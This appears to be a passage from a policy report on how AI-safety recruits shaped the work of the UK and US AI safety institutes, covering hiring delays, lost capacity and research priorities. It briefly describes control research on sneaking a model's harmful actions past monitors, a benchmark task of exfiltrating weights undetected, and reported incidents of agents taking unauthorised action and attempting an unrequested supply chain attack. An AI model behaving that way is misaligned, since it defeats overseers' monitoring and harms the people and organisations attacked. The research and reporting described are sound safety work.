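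The taskforce also signed contracts quickly. It added five partners between its progress reports of 7 September and 30 October 2023, and Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) describes its arrangements with three of them as new contracts. A policy brief by Aipex (2026) mentions British procurements that take 26 months from identifying a need to deployment, but those are probably extreme cases, and buying a working computer system takes longer than buying advice.

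Contractors can also write whole tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale released a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. That was almost three years after the US centre was founded, though the partnership may have begun much later than the centre.

### From hiring times to a delay

Training a replacement would usually have taken longer than hiring one. By the earlier estimate, a capable machine learning engineer needs three to nine months to become a useful evaluator when working beside an experienced colleague, and perhaps a year without one. Hiring adds one or two months in Britain, so a replacement there would have been ready after roughly 4 to 11 months with an experienced colleague, or 13 to 14 months without one. In the US, where hiring takes more than three months, the figures are about 6 to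 12 months and 15 months.

A classified American team might have taken much longer to get ready. If a recruit waited 101 days to be hired and another 205 for a Top Secret clearance, then spent a year learning alone, the total would be about 22 months. Sensible managers would let recruits practise on unclassified tests while they waited, which could save more than half a year.

These times are for individual recruits. The table below gives estimates of when a whole team would have run its first pre-deployment test if it had started in mid-2023 with the same money and access as the UK institute. Each range is a judgment with perhaps a 60% chance of being right.

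| Alternative team | Delay behind the UK institute | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| University evaluation researchers, hired directly | 3–9 months | Learning to test agents and finding experts on cyberattacks and biology |
| Security agencies, on their own subjects only | 6–15 months | Clearances and little practice with language models |
| NIST scientists | 9–18 months | Learning elicitation without an experienced colleague |

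If safety nonprofits had still been willing to advise as contractors, the delays would probably have been near the low end of each range. A test of whether models can escape human control would have taken all three teams longer to build than a first cyber test, and they might not have tried to build it.

The effect of a delay depends on which models came out in the meantime. By January 2025 the UK institute was known to have tested three frontier models before release: Gemini Ultra, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, and o1, which NIST dates to 5 December. A team six months behind would probably have missed only Gemini Ultra, while a team a year behind would have missed all three. Missing Gemini Ultra looks minor in hindsight, because two people with knowledge of that test told TIME that the test revealed no significant new risks. Nobody could have known this beforehand,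 and in October 2023 the taskforce expected a few companies to finish training much stronger models in the first half of 2024.

### A formula for lost capacity

The loss can also be expressed in person-years of testing:

**Capacity lost = N × s × (1 − r) × d**

N is the number of technical staff, and s is the share of them who came from the safety community. The government could have immediately replaced a fraction r of those recruits with people about as good. The remaining posts would have stayed empty for d years.

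The three illustrations use a team of 30, about the size of the UK institute's technical staff in May 2024. Their other inputs are invented.

| Illustration | s | r | d | Calculation | Person-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Half replaceable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 | 7.5 |
| Hard to replace | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2 | 30 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 | 33.6 |

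In the "easy to replace" case, the team loses 4% of its capacity for six months, which it might not notice, while in the "hard to replace" case it loses 56% for two years. The total loss is 56 times larger in the hard case, although no single input accounts for more than a factor of four.

To see which input matters most, one can start from the middle illustration and change one input at a time.

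| Input changed | Lowest loss | Highest loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share, from 0.2 to 0.7 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Fraction replaced at once, from 0.8 to 0.2 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Delay, from 0.5 to 2 years | 3.75 | 15.0 | 11.25 |

Over these ranges, delay affects the loss most, and the safety share, which people argue about most, affects it least. Different ranges could change that order. Raising r, the fraction replaced at once, from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the loss, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the loss by only an eighth. Someone who thinks most recruits were replaceable therefore needs a fairly precise figure for r.

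The inputs are also linked. A share as high as 0.7 is plausible only under the broad definition, which includes software engineers who once took a short course. Those people were among the easiest to replace, so combining that share with an r of 0.2 is unrealistic. A shortage of candidates, by contrast, would both lower r and lengthen d.

For the UK institute in spring 2024, reasonable central values are a share of 0.3, half of the recruits replaceable at once, and a delay of nine months to a year for the others. These values give a loss of 3.4 to 4.5 person-years. More cautious inputs (a share of 0.2, 60% replaceable at once and a six-month delay) give 1.2, and more pessimistic ones (a share of 0.45, 30% replaceable at once and a 15-month delay) give about 12. The true figure was probably between the easy and middle illustrations, or a little above the middle one.

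### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a research director as one person, although a director can bring in others. Suppose three engineers joined because of Irving and would otherwise have stayed in industry. Losing him for a year would then mean losing four person-years of work instead of one. If the three had no ties to the safety community, they would not be counted in s.

Trust with the companies is harder to quantify. British testing was voluntary, so officials had to stay on good terms with the developers, and Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve those relationships. Former colleagues at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have helped. Hogarth thanked people outside the taskforce for "spending their goodwill with company leaders" on its behalf, but did not name them. A replacement team might have received a model two weeks before release instead of the real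 team's four, and the lost testing time would not be counted in the formula.

It also assumes that replacements are as good as the original staff once hired. If the replacements for nine recruits did 20% less useful work, the team would lose 1.8 person-years every year, or 5.4 over three years, which is more than the central estimate of the loss from delay. This figure understates the problem if the missing 20% is skill at elicitation, because a test that is wrongly reassuring about one model could do more harm than skipping several tests.

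Political support, however, might have made d shorter than ordinary government hiring times imply. The government announced the taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, according to Computer Weekly, before it had recruited a research team. That November, after talks led by ministers, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models. A replacement team would therefore have had the money and most of the access. The prime minister was pressing for results before a summit, and unfilled posts would have left money in the budget, so officials could have hired contractors or raised salaries.

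## How recruits' backgrounds affected what the institutes studied

A team recruited from outside the safety community, even if it had arrived on time, might have tested for different things. It is hard to tell how far recruits from that community changed what the institutes studied, because governments may have hired them to work on subjects ministers had already chosen. British ministers turned to catastrophic risks when they employed only one frontier AI researcher, but researchers who came later decided much of what work on those risks involved. Researchers in the US seem to have had less say.

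### Four explanations

Besides recruits' beliefs, ministers' instructions, the access companies gave and the needs of security agencies could all have determined what the institutes studied.

| Main influence | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Recruits' beliefs | New subjects appear soon after particular people arrive, and survive a change of minister |
| Ministers' instructions | Subjects change when ministers change their minds, even if the staff stay |
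| Company access | Teams study whatever the companies' terms allow |
| Security agencies' needs | Cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons get most of the attention |

More than one of these can be true. A minister might order a cyber test because an intelligence agency wants it, then leave the design to a researcher who worries about losing control of AI.

### The change of purpose in June 2023

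*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that British parliamentary committees and regulators concentrated on bias, transparency and jobs from 2016 to 2022, and that the 2021 national AI strategy left catastrophic risks to a section at the end. The government announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023, with the stated purpose of giving Britain "sovereign capabilities" and spreading the use of safe and reliable models.

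Two months later, the taskforce's purpose was safety. In those two months, Sunak had met the heads of the three leading AI companies, and hundreds of experts had signed the declaration on extinction risk. In June he announced the summit and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth's brief was to take forward safety research before the summit, according to Reuters' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023). In March, Hogarth had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He soon told potential recruits that he had £100 million to spend on AI safety, in a message that someone copied to the Effective Altruism Forum as *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*.

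The testers cannot have caused this change, since almost none of them had arrived. The one possible exception is Nitarshan Rajkumar, who joined in April. Hogarth later wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. But the companies' chief executives and the open letters probably mattered more. The safety community's advocacy therefore helped change the taskforce's purpose before its recruits could.

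Ministers narrowed the job further in November. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the new institute would keep the safety research and the department would take back the work on public-sector uses of AI and on British capability.

### From two risks to four

Ministers chose two kinds of risk for the summit, misuse and loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to existing international and domestic processes. But the taskforce planned demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

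The taskforce restored a subject that ministers had largely set aside, which counts against the idea that safety researchers simply narrowed the agenda to catastrophic risks. Hogarth had also brought in people to work on it. The two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project were to develop "social evaluations", according to the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Rumman Chowdhury joined in October to work on societal impacts and safety infrastructure.

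Security officials held three of the seven seats on the taskforce's first advisory board, while Paul Christiano was the only member from an alignment nonprofit. Cyber and biological threats would have been an obvious choice for such a board even without him.

In its founding paper for the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the UK government set out four areas for evaluation.

- **Dual-use capabilities** included help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry and disinformation.
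- **Societal impacts** included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security** meant testing whether attackers could get past a model's safeguards.
- **Loss of control** included a model's ability to deceive its operators, replicate on its own and adapt to attempts to stop it.

The wording of the last item resembles that of ARC Evals, which called its own tests evaluations of "autonomous replication and adaptation". ARC Evals had been a partner of the taskforce since September. Ministers had chosen loss of control as a subject, but the safety community probably supplied the definition that made it testable.

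The most direct evidence that staff affected the choice of subjects came a few months later. Describing its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute said it had begun with significant and plausible risks "where we have been able to establish in-house capability" or find a capable partner. A subject without a specialist therefore had to wait. The institute's first results, published in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards, and its summary of them lists no societal tests.

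### What Irving started

Safety cases are the clearest example of a subject that a recruit, Geoffrey Irving, added to the institute's work. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, similar to the documents that nuclear operators write for regulators. The founding paper's lists of evaluation priorities and example research projects did not include them. Irving started in April 2024, and the institute formed a safety case team shortly afterwards. By August it had announced plans to develop safety cases for models more advanced than those that then existed, with a focus on autonomy and loss of control.

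In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalled that at first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases and the rest on broader questions. By the time he was preparing to leave, he spent about 20% on alignment and 80% across most of the institute's research teams. He could therefore influence research well beyond the team he had helped to start, although advising teams did not necessarily let him choose what they studied.

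The safety case team later split into several teams because different risks required different work. Companies already had safeguards against biological misuse, so the institute could attack those directly. They had no equivalent for AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its users, so the institute's researchers had to invent the defences. One group simulated a monitoring system and another tried to get a model's harmful actions past it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using such monitors, and by July 2026 the institute was attacking the companies' own internal monitors.

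A security agency would have been very unlikely to propose this research in 2024, because no company had a defence to test, no attack of this kind had occurred, and, as Irving acknowledges, experts disagreed widely about whether the threat was plausible. The researchers who chose the topic had to believe already that it might matter.

The same is true of the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's grant fund. Its backers include AI companies, the Canadian and Australian governments, and philanthropic funders such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The institute says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

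Irving's departure should help show how much one person mattered. Neither of the two remaining research directors came from a safety team. If the institute's control and alignment work shrinks over the next two years without instruction from ministers, recruits' beliefs were probably sustaining it. If it continues, either the work has become established there or recent events have made the subject hard to avoid.

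### A count of the institute's posts

The UK institute's blog listed 97 posts from February 2024 to October 2026, 25 of them before the renaming on 14 February 2025 and 72 after. The table groups them by main subject, as judged from their titles and summaries.

| Main subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and safeguards | 3 (12%) | 20 (28%) |
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 (8%) | 18 (25%) |
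| Effects on society | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Mixed tests, methods, tools and news | 18 (72%) | 26 (36%) |
| **Total** | **25** | **72** |

There are too few early posts to support a trend. Of the seven early posts with a single subject, two (29%) were about loss of control, compared with 18 of 46 (39%) later. But two of the early posts on safety cases could reasonably be counted under loss of control. The early share would then be four of eight (50%), and the share would appear to have fallen instead of risen.

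The later figures are more useful. In the 20 months after the government put "security" in its name, the institute published almost as many posts about loss of control and alignment as about cyberattacks, weapons, crime and safeguards combined. But the number of posts is a crude measure of effort, because a short announcement counts as much as a year of experiments, and security work is the most likely to stay unpublished.

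None of the 97 posts has bias or discrimination as its main subject, though some of the general ones may touch on it.

### What the British renaming changed

When the institute's name changed, Peter Kyle promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change", but the same announcement said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, the government's statement to Parliament, titled *AI Security Institute*, said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That was true of most of its published tests, but its official remit had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

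The AI Security Institute's focus changed less than some journalists expected. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". Less than three months later, the institute's *Our Research Agenda* still included both subjects.

| Subject | In the 2023 founding paper | In the May 2025 agenda |
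|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes, as "dual-use science" |
| Crime | Partly | Yes, with its own team |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, mainly as "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes, as "human influence" |
| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes, as a new area called "societal resilience" |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No |

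Irving, Chris Summerfield and Jade Leung, the institute's technical leaders, were all in post before and after the renaming, so ministers' instructions explain why the institute dropped bias as a topic and set up a crime team much better than the recruits' beliefs do. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Four of the later posts are mainly about open-weight models, compared with none of the earlier ones. The founding paper had already committed the institute to considering open models, so Kyle may have sped up this work rather than started it.

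It is harder to tell why loss-of-control research survived. Recruits who cared about it would have defended it, but Kyle supported it too. In his letter to Parliament's science committee, he warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's staff may have suggested that passage, though no public evidence shows who drafted it.

### How much company access mattered

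Access affected the institute's methods more than its subjects. In January 2025, Irving told TIME that some experiments could only take place inside the companies. At the time, the institute lacked the infrastructure, expertise and access to examine the weights of frontier models. But that July it announced research on "white box" control, which looks inside a model for signs of deception. Researchers can develop such methods on open-weight models.

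When he left Google DeepMind, Irving also thought that most of the safety research he wanted to do would fit better inside a company, a view he later called "a bad take". He now thinks that independent researchers can do much more without full access to the newest models than he had assumed, although work that needs such access is still easier inside a company.

Limited access is an even worse explanation for the lack of research on bias. A tester can look for biased answers through an ordinary chat interface, for example by asking for career advice on behalf of two people who differ only in sex. This requires no secret information or early copy of a model. The institute could have published a series of such tests in 2024 if it had prioritized them.

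### The US centre as a comparison

Both institutes had a prominent alignment researcher in a senior post, Christiano in Washington and Irving in London, but only the British one is known to have built a large programme on alignment and control. Recruits' beliefs were therefore probably not enough to determine the agenda.

The American institute's agenda was closer to the British one in 2024. That autumn, the two institutes jointly tested how well Claude could do software engineering tasks that could speed up AI research, an ability relevant to fears of losing control of AI. President Biden also told the American institute to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

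The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the centre in June 2025 and made it the AI industry's main contact in the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed this as a continuation of the centre's core mission. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the group's president praised the focus on security vulnerabilities and on domestic and foreign models. The centre's later publications included the chemistry benchmark from Scale and assessments of DeepSeek and Kimi models.

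In the US, Elizabeth Kelly left as director four months before that renaming, but the change of president came before both and is the more likely cause of them. Christiano remained at the centre, with the same views about AI, while its published work moved towards cyberattacks, chemistry and competition with China. Those subjects suit the Commerce Department and the security agencies.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the British institute had several times as much money and could pursue research that might never lead to a routine test. The American centre also studied how agents cheat in evaluations, a topic that interests alignment researchers, and it may also have done work it never published. Still, the simplest reading is that recruits' beliefs affected the research agenda only where the government allowed it.

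### The case that the institutes neglected present harms

Critics of the institutes' priorities argue that the safety community drew attention and money away from people whom AI systems were already hurting. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, accepts in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks deserve attention. But it argues that effective altruism and longtermism deal poorly with AI's social and political effects, and that they get more than their share of resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

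The UK institute's grants give this argument some support. The Alignment Project received £27 million, at least six times as much as the institute's systemic safety grants, which covered AI's effects on society. Those grants went to 20 projects at up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. Other governments, companies and donors supplied part of the £27 million, so the gap in the institute's own spending was smaller.

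After the renaming, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, made a narrower criticism to Meyer. He said that the harms AI causes through bias, discrimination and invasion of privacy were well established, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with them.

Kyle replied that his department handled bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. There is a reasonable case for this division, since someone checking whether a bank's lending system discriminates needs the bank's data and knowledge of equality law more than an unreleased frontier model. But it works only if the other programmes have enough money and skilled staff, and Kyle gave no figures for them in his letter.

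The institute has also done a good deal of research on society. Its study of how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science*, and others examined how people use chatbots for political information and why models flatter their users. It analysed 177,000 tools to track the tasks that AI agents perform, and ran a pilot study of AI and productivity with a government unit. These are present concerns, and few depend on a belief that AI might cause human extinction.

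But some of this work has a second purpose. In one of the institute's experiments, a player acting as a detective chats with a target and tries to work out the target's gender. The target has instructions either to be honest or to deceive, and an AI can play either role. The institute uses the game to study manipulation, which its agenda also calls a critical link in the chain of events that could lead to loss of control.

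The early hiring of Chowdhury and the secondees shows that Hogarth wanted social research, but not that it had equal standing. The institute's first test results, published seven months after it announced her recruitment, included no societal tests. By then the social research had passed to Summerfield, whose background was in human cognition rather than discrimination. The critics are therefore largely right about bias, but wrong to suggest that the institute ignored present harms in general. The neglect of bias began while it was still in the official remit, so Kyle is not solely to blame. The staff's interests and skills probably explain part of it.

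Khlaaf (2025) made a different complaint on behalf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She had led Trail of Bits' cyber project with the taskforce, so she knew some of the work first-hand. She saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of frontier AI, and warned that superficial testing could get systems approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

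The government had announced the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on the same day, which was a good example of what she was criticizing. But her complaint is about independence rather than subject matter, and it would apply to testers from any background. A team of former GCHQ staff would have needed the same companies' permission to test an unreleased model.

### Subjects that would probably have been missing

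The table gives rough chances that a British government team with no one from the safety community would have made each subject a regular part of its work by the end of 2025, given the same money, access and ministerial instructions.

| Subject | Chance | Who would probably have pushed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 95% | GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 90% | Defence scientists |
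| Attacks on safeguards | 85% | Security testers, and companies wanting help |
| Persuasion and effects on society | 75% | Psychologists and social scientists |
| Models that copy themselves | 40% | Ministers, who had named loss of control |
| AI control and safety cases for loss of control | 20% | A few academics |
| Large alignment grants | 10% | Almost nobody |

Self-replication gets a middling figure because ministers had asked for work on loss of control, so any team would have had to test something under that heading. A team without safety researchers might have chosen ordinary reliability, such as whether a model follows instructions. The institute's benchmark divides self-replication into 50 tasks. One tests whether a model can copy out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring program detecting it. Writing that task required someone who had thought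 carefully about how a model might escape.

A team without safety staff would also have been somewhat more likely to publish on bias in 2024, because British officials had worked on bias for years. Kyle would presumably have stopped that work in 2025 anyway.

Without recruits from the AI safety community, the UK institute would still have studied most of these subjects eventually. In summer 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply chain attack that nobody had asked for. After an incident like that, almost any testing team would have started to study control. The institute had begun planning safety cases about two years earlier, and had published its first paper on control and its self-replication benchmark in spring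 2025. The recruits probably led it to start on those subjects about one to two years sooner, and the alignment grants might never have happened without them.
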